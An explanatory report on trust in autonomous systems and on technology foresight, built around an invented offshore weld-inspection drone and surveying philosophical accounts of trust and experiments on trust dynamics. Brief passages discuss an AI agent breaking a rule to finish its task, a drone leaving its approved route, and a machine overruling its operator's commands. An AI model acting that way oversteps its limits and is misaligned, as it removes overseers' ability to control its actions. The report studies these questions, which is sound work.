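# Trust in autonomous systems and its role in technology foresight

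## What autonomous systems and technology foresight are

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in conditions its designers did not fully specify. Examples include driverless cars, some underwater survey vehicles, and AI agents, which use an AI model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. People who use such a system depend on it but cannot check or control each of its actions. Engineers, psychologists and regulators therefore study when people trust these systems and when they should.

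Technology foresight is the organised study of how technology might develop over the long term, done to guide present decisions. Governments, armed forces and research funders use it to choose what to investigate and what to prepare for.

### Automatic and autonomous systems

*Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016), a study for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that funds research on engineering safety, describes autonomous systems in its glossary as "outward looking". They gather information about their surroundings, interpret it and make decisions as those surroundings change. Most machines that run unattended are automatic instead, and the glossary gives dishwashers, car washes and anti-lock brakes as examples. Their designers know in advance which quantities matter and place a sensor for each, so the machine has nothing to interpret. A dishwasher,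 for example, fills, heats and drains in a fixed order, and each step begins when a sensor registers the right water level or temperature.

Some engineers distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones by their ability to choose. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), a survey of underwater and aerial vehicles, describes an automatic system as carrying out a pre-programmed task and an autonomous one as selecting among several possible sequences of actions to reach its goal. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) adds that the system must follow rules while reaching its goal. For example, an autonomous tractor must till the field while staying out of the ditches, and it needs a safe way to abandon the task when the goal and the rules conflict.

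These definitions do not clearly separate autonomous systems from automatic ones. The Lloyd's Register Foundation lists the aircraft autopilot as an example of robotics and autonomous systems, whereas the 2020 survey warns against mistaking the automatic systems in modern flight control for autonomous ones. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) predicts that scholars will keep disputing where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins.

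The word "autonomous" causes trouble partly because it has an older meaning in philosophy and law, where an autonomous person reflects and acts on their own principles. Krause (2021) points out in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* that nobody in defence engineering means that. When engineers write that a drone "decides", they mean that its software selects one of several actions based on its data. *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper by aviation specialists for the international Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Panel, recommended that the panel leave autonomy out of its scope and describe automation by the particular system, task and context.

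### An inspection drone on an offshore platform

An autonomous system could be a drone kept in a weatherproof box on an offshore oil platform. At set times it takes off, flies around the structure and photographs the welds. Its software makes two decisions that people used to make: whether to continue the flight or return to the box, based on the wind it measures, and whether each weld in the photographs is sound or cracked.

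This drone is invented, but companies have already built much of it. Kassai (2026), in *Tiny Drones Help Tackle Shell's Million-Dollar Hurricane Problem*, reported in October that Shell expected to install a drone before the end of the year on one of its Mars platforms, about 130 miles south of New Orleans. After a hurricane, inspectors normally have to fly out by helicopter to examine the platform before its crew can return, which can take a whole day. A drone kept in a hurricane-proof box on the platform could start inspecting sooner and send its pictures to shore by satellite. By October, Shell had already demonstrated such flights from Mars, according to Pallanich (2026) in *Shell Advances Drone Operations in the US Gulf*.

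In the North Sea, the engineering company Aker Solutions has installed a drone and a docking station on the Edvard Grieg platform, some 180 kilometres from the coast. Descriptions of the drone's first flight show how loosely people use the vocabulary of autonomy. Aker Solutions announced an "autonomous drone system", though a pilot in Stavanger controlled the flight. Aker BP, which operates the platform, called the same flight remote-controlled. Both descriptions are partly right, because the drone can navigate autonomously but a human is in charge of the mission.

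The next step Aker Solutions has in mind is no clearer. In gCaptain's *Norway takes drone inspections of offshore oil platform to a new level*, its managers said that people would one day program the flight paths beforehand and a single pilot would watch several drones. That would remove most of the steering. But a drone that follows a fixed path whatever happens is closer to the dishwasher than to the tractor, however few people are watching it. The invented drone is more autonomous because nobody has specified in advance which gust should end the flight or what every crack looks like.

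### Why autonomy is a matter of degree and of setting

The invented drone could have a great deal of autonomy in one job and little in the other. Its owner might let it turn back from high wind without asking, but still require an engineer to confirm its assessment of every weld. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) therefore defines autonomy relative to a task: a system is autonomous for that task if it can turn the request into a successful series of actions without the user's help. According to Krause, the degree of autonomy in military systems depends on the command relationship between operator and machine, the kinds of decision that people hand over, and the machine's maturity and reliability.

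Many organisations have numbered the degrees of autonomy. Car engineers, for instance, grade automated driving by where the car can drive itself, which parts of the driving it handles and who takes over when it cannot continue, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025). A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them of little help to designers. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the task force's co-chairs objected that a single level suggests a vehicle works in one way for a whole mission, when the division of work between person and computer may change from phase to phase. A drone, for example, might need no help on a calm outward leg but a good deal of help landing in a crosswind.

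A more capable machine is not necessarily more autonomous. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something developers choose. A program that can only do arithmetic but runs all day unsupervised has much more autonomy than a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

The setting matters as much as the machine. A robot that welds car bodies on a production line works behind barriers, and engineers can test it in roughly the conditions it will meet. Without barriers, the Lloyd's Register Foundation observes, designers can no longer list all the critical conditions, let alone reproduce them for repeated tests. The same drone, running the same software, would therefore pose an easier problem inside a closed hangar than on a platform in the Gulf of Mexico, where it has to cope with salt on its lens and gusts around the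 derrick.

### Who depends on such a system

The operator, here an inspection engineer in an onshore control room, needs to know from minute to minute whether the drone is still doing a task it can do well. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) made it a design requirement that people be able to tell whether a system is working within its "envelope of competence", and to act if it is not.

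The crew have no screen or controls. They are bystanders when the drone passes overhead, and they go on living above the welds it has classed as sound. Any protection they get has to be in place before the flight. A passenger in a driverless car is in much the same position, except that the car can hurt its passenger directly. The drone carries nobody, but helicopters bring people to the platform through the same airspace, so the system on Edvard Grieg includes a two-way link to the platform's helicopter landing officer.

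For the organisation that buys the drone, results over several years matter more than any one flight. Kassai reported that Shell put its investment "in the thousands", against savings of nearly $50 million over three years if production restarts a day earlier after strong storms. Aker BP also wants to free up offshore beds for people working on new projects.

A regulator needs evidence that will hold for flights it never sees. Shell spent two years obtaining its waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. The waiver covers what Pallanich describes as "self-approved" flights beyond the pilot's line of sight, so the regulator seems to rely on Shell's judgement as well as on the aircraft.

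These interests can conflict over a single software setting. If the drone turns back at the first strong gust, the crew are safer from a falling machine, but the company waits longer for its survey. If the software reports every doubtful shadow on a weld as a crack, the company pays for needless checks, but if it reports only the obvious ones, the crew bear the risk of those it misses. A drone that stays out in too much wind may crash within minutes, in view of the operator, whereas a missed crack can stay hidden until the next inspection or until the weld fails.

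This report distinguishes trust, trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is the attitude of someone who expects a system to serve their ends and could be harmed if it does not. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, and of the people behind it, that would make such trust deserved. Reliance is the observable act of depending on a system, which can occur with or without trust. A worker who flies back to the platform because the roster requires it relies on the drone's survey, even if they do not trust the drone.

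The definition of trustworthiness should include the people behind an autonomous system because hardly anyone outside the manufacturer can examine the system itself. The Lloyd's Register Foundation wanted public trust to extend to the companies that build, install and maintain these systems, and to regulators and governments.

### What technology foresight is

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as the wind speed on Tuesday or the year by which half of all platforms will have a drone, and anyone can later compare it with the outcome. Foresight produces a set of priorities for the present. The science-policy scholar Ben Martin defined it in 1995 as a systematic attempt to look into the longer-term future of science, technology, the economy and society, to identify the research and technologies likely to bring the greatest benefits. Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues (2024), in *Foresight*,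 a history of the field from the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research in Germany, add that foresight workers explore several possible futures rather than trying to predict one.

In practice the two overlap. People in many parts of the world use both words for the same activity, and a foresight study may well contain expectations for specific dates that a reader can check. The main tools differ in how close they come to prediction.

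In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The organisers might send a few hundred engineers the statement "Drones on most offshore platforms classify cracks in welds without human review" and ask in which year it will come true. They then share the spread of answers, and each engineer may revise the first estimate. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the rest. But Cuhls and colleagues call the feedback a "psychological anchor", and if the answers converge in the second round, some of that agreement may come from the anchor rather than new knowledge.

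A scenario is a detailed description of a possible future, used to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. An oil company might describe one future in which regulators let a single pilot watch ten drones, and another in which a collision with a helicopter grounds them all for three years. If its plan to give up its inspection helicopters works only in the first, the company has found a weakness in the plan without needing to know which future will occur.

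Roadmaps list expected steps in chronological order so that planners can see what has to come first. The timelines in the Lloyd's Register Foundation review are a simple version. They place robots that assist with inspection in the first five years, and robots that do some basic inspection and maintenance completely on their own ten to fifteen years ahead.

An expert panel is the simplest tool and often supplies the material for the others. The organisers bring together people with different knowledge, let them argue, and write up the findings, which depend heavily on who was invited.

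Technology foresight methods grew largely out of American defence planning. In 1945 the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán led *Toward New Horizons*, a study of the science that the US air forces would need, and the Air Force repeated the exercise roughly once a decade until 1995. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation founded in 1948 that did much of its early work for the military, developed scenarios and the Delphi survey in the 1950s. Its researchers aimed to predict the future. According to Cuhls and colleagues, that approach dominated from the 1950s to the 1970s, and work on several possible futures emerged alongside it from the 1960s.

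Japan ran a national Delphi survey every five years from 1970. Elsewhere the method almost disappeared after Harold Sackman published a harsh critique of it in 1975, although Cuhls and colleagues think Sackman objected more to how people used the surveys than to the method itself. Interest returned after John Irvine and Ben Martin compared the foresight work of several countries in 1984. In the early 1990s Germany repeated the Japanese survey, and Britain, France and South Korea followed with national programmes. Governments wanted to know which technologies would keep their industries competitive. Later programmes started more often from social problems, and they consulted citizens as well as specialists.

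### Where the two subjects meet

Several foresight studies have said that wider use of autonomous systems would depend on trust. The U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* (2010), the successor to von Kármán's study, said the gains from autonomy would depend on new methods for establishing "trust in autonomy". In 2016, the Defense Science Board called trust "core" to the US military's wider adoption of autonomy, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation warned that the market for autonomous systems would not develop without public trust.

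They used the word in different senses. The U.S. Air Force lacked a way to do verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification meets the need. That is a gap in the evidence of trustworthiness. The Lloyd's Register Foundation was worried about the attitude of people who use machines they do not understand. For the platform, a better method of testing the drone's crack detection would do much to address the first problem. It would help with the second only if the crew heard about the tests and believed the people who ran them.

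## What it means to trust a machine

Most research on trust in machines takes its ideas from research on trust between people, and engineers and psychologists have generally found that these ideas carry over well enough to be useful. Some philosophers, however, hold that nobody can trust a machine in the proper sense, and that people who say they do are either relying on it or trusting someone else. The dispute matters in practice to the owner of the inspection drone, because each view suggests different things to check before the crew return to their quarters above the welds.

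### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic equipment, explains how trust, which is an attitude, can lead to reliance, which is an act. A person's beliefs about a machine affect how much they trust it, and that trust affects whether they intend to use it. Whether they then rely on it also depends on other factors, such as their workload and their confidence in their own skill.

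An engineer who has seen the drone find many cracks may trust its reports and still examine every photograph because company rules require it. A colleague with a backlog may accept every report unread without trusting the drone. The company's records would show that the colleague relies on the drone more, so they are a poor measure of how much either engineer trusts it.

Much of the work on what makes a machine seem trustworthy goes back to a model of trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They argued that predictability is not enough for trust. A manager who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, but employees will not risk bringing bad news. Similarly, if a drone misses every crack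 in shadow, an engineer could plan around the fault, but its predictability would not make the crew any more willing to sleep above a shaded weld.

Mayer and colleagues traced trust to the ability, benevolence and integrity that people see in one another. These qualities can vary separately. A mentor may know the company well and have honourable principles, yet feel no attachment to a junior employee. The mentor may then use what the junior confides to help the company at the junior's expense.

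Their definition applies only if the trusting person sees the other party as acting with a will, so it is unclear whether it covers the drone. Lee and See dealt with this by matching each quality to something people can find out about a machine. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the drone.

| Ground for trusting a person | Counterpart in a machine | What to check on the drone |
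|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in the particular task | Performance: what the machine does, and how reliably | How many known cracks it finds, and how it flies in wind |
| Integrity: keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts | Process: whether its algorithms suit the situation | How the software tells a crack from rust, and whether the method works on wet steel |
| Benevolence: wanting to do the trusting person good | Purpose: why the designers built it, and whether the present use fits their intentions | Whether they meant it for offshore welds or for, say, road bridges |

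Evidence about one aspect of a machine's reliability supports guesses about others. A drone's long record of good inspections suggests that its method is sound, and an engineer who understands the method can estimate how the drone will perform in weather it has not yet flown in.

The match between benevolence and purpose is the weakest. Lee and See concede that automation "lacks intentionality" but say that it embodies its designers' intentions. Those intentions need not favour the person at risk. If the designers mainly wanted to make inspections cheaper, the drone could serve its purpose perfectly and still give the crew little reason to trust it.

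There is also some experimental evidence that people hand over control to machines and to other people for different reasons. Lee and See describe a study by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some knew they were delegating to an automatic controller, while others thought they were delegating to another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants who thought others would see them as untrustworthy were more likely to hand the pump to the supposed human, but this made no difference when they knew it was a machine. Trust in the controller predicted delegation better than trust in the supposed human did. The experimenters suggested that operators feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when they work with a machine.

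### Betrayal and disappointment

The philosopher Annette Baier made the difference between trust and reliance central to the study of trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she argues that to trust someone is to rely on their good will, whereas one can rely on a person's habits, fears or greed without trusting them. For example, customers may have to keep buying from a local shop after someone has poisoned food there. Even if they no longer trust other people, they can rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit.

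Baier used this distinction to explain why some failures feel like betrayal. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never kept those habits for their benefit.

Later philosophers distinguished trust from reliance in other ways. In 2014, Katherine Hawley described trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", which she identified as commitment. On her view, as Simion and Kelp (2023) explain in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, trustworthy people are careful about what they commit to and keep their commitments, whatever their motives. Someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer, but has made no commitment to the shop and so lets nobody down by staying at home.

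Hawley's account also covers distrust, which according to *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* had received far less attention from philosophers than trust. It allows for cases where neither attitude makes sense. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, gives the example of a doctor whom one neither trusts nor distrusts to repair a car. The crew could likewise neither trust nor distrust the drone to put out a fire, since nobody has told them that it would.

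Suppose the drone misses a crack because spray has covered its lens. On these accounts, the crew can be disappointed in the drone, as they might be in a broken lamp. If they then learn that the manufacturer knew about the problem and hid it, they have good reason to feel betrayed by the manufacturer rather than the drone. A company that followed Hawley would therefore write down who has promised what to whom, and check whether those who made the promises can keep them.

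Another idea in Baier's essay fits autonomous systems better than good will does. Baier suggested that trusting someone usually means giving them a particular thing to care for and some discretion over how to do it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has exceeded the discretion the parents gave and is untrustworthy as a babysitter, however kind the intention. The drone's owner also gives it limited discretion, over when to turn back and which welds to report. So one would check how the software behaves at the limits of its task, for example whether it would leave its approved route and fly over the crew to get a better picture of a suspected crack.

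### The case against trusting machines

In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI proposed that trustworthiness should extend to AI technology as well as to the people and organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argued that this was a mistake.

Ryan identified five components of trust between people. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if the other fails. They also believe the other has a suitable motive, and may feel betrayed by a failure. AI can meet the first three conditions. For instance, the crew can be confident in the drone, the drone can be good at finding cracks, and the crew is vulnerable to its mistakes.

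Ryan argues that AI can neither betray anyone nor have the motives that trust requires. If trust requires good will, AI doesn't qualify because it lacks the feelings that would let it respond to someone's dependence on it. If trust requires a commitment to do what one ought, AI doesn't qualify because nobody can properly hold it responsible. Some theorists define trust as a rational prediction of what another party will do, and AI could meet that definition. Ryan classes this as reliance rather than trust, and illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the law. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be odd to call him trustworthy.

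Ryan limited the argument to AI built for specific tasks and described more general AI as speculative. Today's AI agents handle a much wider range of tasks. But the argument depends on feeling and responsibility, and handling more tasks does not by itself give an agent either.

An obvious objection to the view that trust requires the possibility of betrayal is that people often talk about trusting machines. *Trustworthy AI*, a reply to critics of Simion and Kelp's approach, points out that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that has not passed a safety test in years. Cars cannot betray anyone, so if the view is right, these people are wrong, and its defenders need to explain why. Ryan calls such trust misplaced, while Durán and Pozzi treat it as a figure of speech.

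The fact that people talk about trusting machines does not settle whether machines can be trusted, since people also say that a car "refuses" to start. Ryan's more important concern is responsibility. If a software fault causes a driverless car to crash, the manufacturer should not be able to blame the car, and Ryan fears that calling AI "trustworthy" makes this easier. Ryan would prefer the term "reliable AI". On this approach, the drone's owner would assess how reliably the drone works separately from whether the companies behind it deserve trust. Good evidence of the drone's reliability could not make up for gaps in the evidence about the companies.

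### Obligations that come from a machine's function

Simion and Kelp think that accounts of trustworthiness based on good will or character were made for people, and that we should not have to settle whether a machine has a will before asking whether it is trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, which for a machine come from its function.

They first consider whether Hawley's commitments could serve this purpose, with the designers' plans in place of promises. But a cancer-detection program designed so badly that it cannot recognise the most ordinary tumours would still do everything in its design plan, so it would count as just as trustworthy as a program that finds them. Hawley's view also allows people to be trustworthy by making few commitments, but a driverless car with no commitment to drive anyone anywhere would not be a good example of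 trustworthy AI.

Simion and Kelp distinguish two sources of function. A design function comes from what the designers intended. An etiological function is something useful that things of a certain kind have done in the past, which helps explain why they still exist. In this sense, the function of a heart is to pump blood and the function of a knife is to cut. When the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority. Cancer-detection programs exist because they find tumours, so one that misses ordinary tumours fails in its obligations even if it matches its design exactly.

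Their definition also allows for degrees. A machine is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligations in that task, and less trustworthy the further it falls short. A machine is trustworthy without qualification if it comes close enough to that maximum on all the tasks that matter in the context. The context also determines what else the machine must do, such as explain its decisions. A credit-scoring program should be able to explain a refusal, because applicants need to know how to improve their score, whereas patients may gain little from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis.

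Suppose the drone's specification covers only cracks longer than five centimetres, though shorter ones can be dangerous at some joints. A drone that found every long crack would pass verification but still fall short on Simion and Kelp's account, because oil companies use inspection drones to find dangerous cracks. The owner would also have to validate the specification by asking whether it covers what inspection is for.

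*Beyond the algorithm*, a paper on rival accounts of trustworthy AI, praises this approach for keeping trustworthiness distinct from reliability without requiring good will. But a machine's history is an uncertain guide to what it ought to do. Companies may keep buying inspection drones mainly because they cost less than helicopters. If so, it is unclear why the drone's obligation should be to find cracks rather than to save money. A new kind of machine also has hardly any history. Ryan could also accept that a drone which misses cracks is defective but deny that it is untrustworthy, because a drone cannot be blamed.

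### Trust in people and institutions

Another reply to the sceptics is that people who say they trust a machine really trust the people or organisations behind it. Ryan accepts that such trust is possible. Users of the auction site eBay, for example, rely on its software to process a sale, but they trust the company to protect them from fraud. Durán and Pozzi attribute a middle position to the philosopher Philip Nickel. In this view, people give an AI system discretion and form expectations about what it ought to do, but its designers have the duty to meet those expectations.

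Trust in an institution differs from trust in a person. Lee and See cite research by Tan and Tan, who found that employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on whether they thought it was just and supported them. People also trust engineers they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the profession. On the platform, the crew's trust in the operating company may therefore depend less on the drone's results than on how the company responded the last time a worker reported a dangerous weld.

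Some philosophers doubt that the difference between trust and reliance applies to organisations. Bennett (2023) counts Hawley among them in *Trusting groups*. If Hawley was right, moving the crew's trust from the drone to the manufacturer does not escape the sceptic's problem, because a company may be no more capable of betrayal than a drone. Durán and Pozzi, by contrast, think it reasonable to call the World Health Organization trustworthy because it puts global public health first in its decisions. Their view seems closer to how people respond to corporate wrongdoing, and a company, unlike a drone, can at least make promises and answer for them in court.

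An autonomous system usually involves several organisations. McGarry (2021), in *Trust Me?*, reported on an online workshop that researchers from Lancaster and Nottingham ran for 22 experts, 16 of them from universities. The participants mapped who was involved in a given system and how they were connected. McGarry concluded that trust is a "distributed concern", spread over a network of relationships among users, companies, regulators and other systems. The workshop was a discussion of about three and a half hours, so it can show which relationships experts think of but not how much each one matters.

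Drones came up repeatedly. One participant said that regulators worry about them falling or hitting buildings, while many members of the public want to know who is looking at the pictures the drones take. Often nobody is, because the software uses each frame to check for obstacles and then deletes it, but the participant said that people do not believe this. Better obstacle avoidance would not reassure them, because their doubts are about the operator.

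Another participant was building software that recommends services, such as doctors, based on the opinions of people the user already trusts. If a recommendation turned out badly, the developers could say that the user's friend had made it, but the participant thought this might be a "cheap excuse", because the software had chosen which friends' opinions to show. The drone's manufacturer might similarly argue that its software only sorts photographs and that an engineer makes the final judgement. That would be a poor defence if the engineer never saw the photographs the software left out. The owner should therefore find out, for each relationship in the network, who depends on whom and who will answer for a failure. The operator also needs to know this because, as participants noted, people tend to blame the human overseer when an autonomous system goes wrong.

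### Competence and integrity

*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) uses a simpler model from management research, because that field deals with organisations as well as people. In this model, trust depends on competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). People judge competence task by task, but they take someone's integrity in one matter as a sign of how that person will behave in others. A single failure of integrity may therefore end their trust when a single incompetent act would not.

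One reviewer objected that reliability is a sign of competence, not a part of it. Devitt replied with the example of a skilled, experienced carpenter who has started drinking after a divorce and no longer does dependable work. The drone could similarly have excellent software and thousands of flying hours but a camera mount that salt has begun to corrode. Its past record would not show the corrosion, so the owner would also need to check its present condition.

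Integrity is harder to find in a machine. Devitt suggests that it may belong instead to the engineers, designers and company representatives. If they report the technical facts honestly to experts such as regulators, the system may not need to convey anything about integrity to its users. Separating competence from integrity in this way makes sense for the drone. Engineers can test its competence on welds with known cracks, and an auditor can find out whether the manufacturer disclosed its failed tests and whether the people who certified the drone would lose money by rejecting it.

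The division works less well for an AI agent, which may break a rule to finish its task. Even an honest developer may be unable to predict when this will happen. Evaluators would then have to test the agent itself for something like integrity, whether or not philosophers agree to call it that.

### When the machine must assess the person

All these accounts treat the human as the one who decides whether to trust. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, think this is adequate for getting people to accept machines but too narrow for trusted autonomy. They argue that if both parties are autonomous, each has to establish trust in itself and then in the other. The machine therefore needs some way to assess the human.

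This does not require the machine to feel anything. Suppose the operator orders the drone to stay out in a rising wind. The operator may know that the wind is about to drop, or may be tired and looking at the wrong screen, or the command may come from an intruder on the radio link. Allowing the drone to overrule its operator could prevent harm from a bad command, but the drone might also refuse a good one. Abbass and colleagues mention research on machines that reject a goal when, for example, carrying it out would be illegal. At the Lancaster and Nottingham workshop, a participant described a gentler approach, in which the system questions a doubtful instruction and explains its objection before it accepts or declines. An owner who took this problem seriously would test the operator and the drone together and include some bad orders.

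Abbass and colleagues also summarise an argument by the researcher Ron Sun about motivation. People can learn what a machine does in each situation when the setting is predictable. When it isn't, they can still predict the machine's behaviour if they know its goals. After a hurricane, nobody can predict what wreckage the drone will meet or what route it will take to avoid it. But an engineer who knows that the drone's software always prioritises a safe return over a complete survey can expect it to come back early if the wreckage slows it down.

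Motivation here means the order of priorities in the software, so it does not require the good will that Baier had in mind. A count of cracks found would not reveal that order, so the engineers would have to set up situations in which priorities conflict, such as a low battery with one critical weld still to photograph, and see which one the software follows.

Knowing a machine's priorities may not be enough to trust it if it can also find new ways to pursue them. In another chapter that Abbass and colleagues summarise, Bringsjord and Naveen present a computer-generated proof that an artificial agent which is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy in the eyes of a fully informed, rational observer. The result depends on their definitions of those terms. They conclude that such machines, like people, need legal and ethical limits on what they may do. One such limit could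 be a boundary around the helicopter deck that the drone's software prevents it from crossing, whatever it is trying to photograph.

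## How a person's trust rises and falls

A person has some trust in a machine before they first use it, and that trust changes with the results they see. Psychologists commonly divide trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the person's workload, the risks of the task and how confident they are that they could do it themselves. Learned trust comes from what they know about the particular machine, at first from its reputation and later from their own experience.

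### The cycle of trust and reliance

Suppose an engineer who is new to the inspection drone has read the manufacturer's description and heard a colleague praise the drone. The engineer begins by accepting most of its reports and personally checking one photograph in five. If the checks match the drone's reports, the engineer's trust grows and they check fewer photographs. If they find a crack the drone missed, their trust falls and they check more. The more they check, the more new evidence they have the next time they revise their opinion.

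Lee and See describe this as a closed loop, which can lead people to trust a machine more or less than its reliability justifies. People watch a highly trusted machine less closely, so their trust may keep growing even if the machine sometimes fails. People who distrust a machine may stop using it and then see no evidence that could change their minds. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) reports that soldiers in Iraq received a fully operational combat robot called SWORD in 2007 but never used it in the field. Malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly, and the soldiers did not trust it to work safely.

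The loop can also turn a small difference in initial trust into a large one. One operator may have just enough trust to switch a machine on, and another slightly too little. The first sees it work and trusts it more, while the second keeps working by hand and may come to trust it less.

How much users can still learn about a machine they distrust depends on what it does. An engineer who no longer relies on a drone's crack detection can still compare its reports with the photographs, but an operator who takes over the steering cannot see how the drone would have landed by itself. Lee and See suggest that this lack of evidence is one reason trust may not fully recover after a machine improves. People who keep a distrusted machine running, however, may gather more evidence about it than before. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators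 of a simulated plant checked distrusted automatic controllers more often than the others.

### Successes and failures

Much of the later research builds on an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) summarises its design. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater. They could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. They completed 10 practice runs and 50 further runs over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each run. On runs 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

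The faults continued to affect trust for several runs. According to Lee and See, the effect is largest immediately and then fades exponentially. After a temporary fault, trust falls and then gradually recovers. If the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it.

Lee's later experiments used the same kind of plant. Operators' trust, their confidence in their own control and their individual biases together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the automatic controllers. Operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted the machine more than themselves. An engineer who is excellent at reading photographs might therefore keep reading them even if the drone is good.

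Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults in 50 runs, so the faults might have had such a large effect because they were rare. Yang and colleagues tested this with an automatic aid that failed much more often. It was correct 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Their 75 participants memorised pictures and then picked out the familiar one in each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they made a first choice, saw the aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

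A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points. Roughly three correct recommendations were therefore needed to make up for a wrong one, even when the aid failed often. Trust rose most when participants had chosen wrongly and the aid corrected them, and fell most when they gave up a correct choice to follow bad advice. They lost less trust when they ignored bad advice and answered correctly.

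Partly forgiving a drone for errors that cause no harm could be dangerous on an oil platform. An engineer who happens to notice a crack that the drone missed may think little of the error, even though the drone would have made the same one if nobody had looked.

The aid's overall reliability had no significant effect on how far a single success or failure moved trust. But a less reliable aid failed more often, and the losses of trust added up. After the last pair, average trust was 57 points in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. Participants who scored ten points higher on general willingness to trust machines also finished with about four or five points more trust in the aid. These exact numbers may not carry over to inspection work, because the experiment lasted about half an hour and a wrong answer could cost participants at most part of a small bonus.

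### What affects trust in robots

Hancock and colleagues combined earlier studies to find out which factors matter most to trust in robots. They found 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010, but only 10 papers with usable correlations and 11 with usable experimental comparisons. In the experiments, the average difference in trust between groups, across all factors, was 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

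| Factor | Examples | Average difference in trust | Experimental studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance | Reliability, false alarms | 0.71 | 2 |
| Robot's other attributes | Personality, human likeness, closeness | 0.47 | 8 |
| Environment | Type of task, teamwork | 0.47 | 5 |
| Person | Experience, personality | −0.02 | 2 |

A robot's performance ranks first among the influences on trust, but that ranking rests on only two experiments. The correlational results also suggest that performance matters, since its correlation with trust is 0.34, compared with 0.03 for the robot's other attributes. The low correlation for those attributes casts some doubt on the experimental result, in which their effect looks much larger.

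The figure for personal characteristics is close to zero, but it rests on only two experiments, one of which found almost no effect and the other a large negative one. Hancock and colleagues attributed the result to the shortage of studies, and it doesn't establish that people are all alike. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, an update of their analysis, found significant factors in all three categories: the robot, the context and the person.

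Most of the studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust only once, after people had finished with the robot. They can show that people end up trusting reliable robots more, but not how that trust changed along the way. *A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* suggests that better performance raises trust most when people are unsure how reliable a robot will be, although only one of its two statistical models gave a significant result.

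### A mathematical model of trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose a model that predicts someone's trust from the machine's record of successes and failures. They represent trust by a Beta distribution, a standard statistical curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, set its shape. Its average is the predicted trust:

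trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. The starting values of a and b represent the person's initial trust in the machine. Guo and Yang estimate these four values separately for each person.

For example, an engineer's a and b might both start at 2, with a weight of 1 for each success and 4 for each failure.

| Event | a | b | Trust |
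|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| One failure | 12 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 24 more successes | 36 | 6 | 0.86 |
| A second failure | 36 | 10 | 0.78 |

It takes 24 successes to undo one failure, even though a failure has only four times the weight of a success. Before the failure, a was six times b. The failure added 4 to b, so a has to grow by six times 4, or 24, to restore the ratio. Higher trust takes more successes to regain. If trust had been 0.95, with a nineteen times b, recovery would have taken 76 successes.

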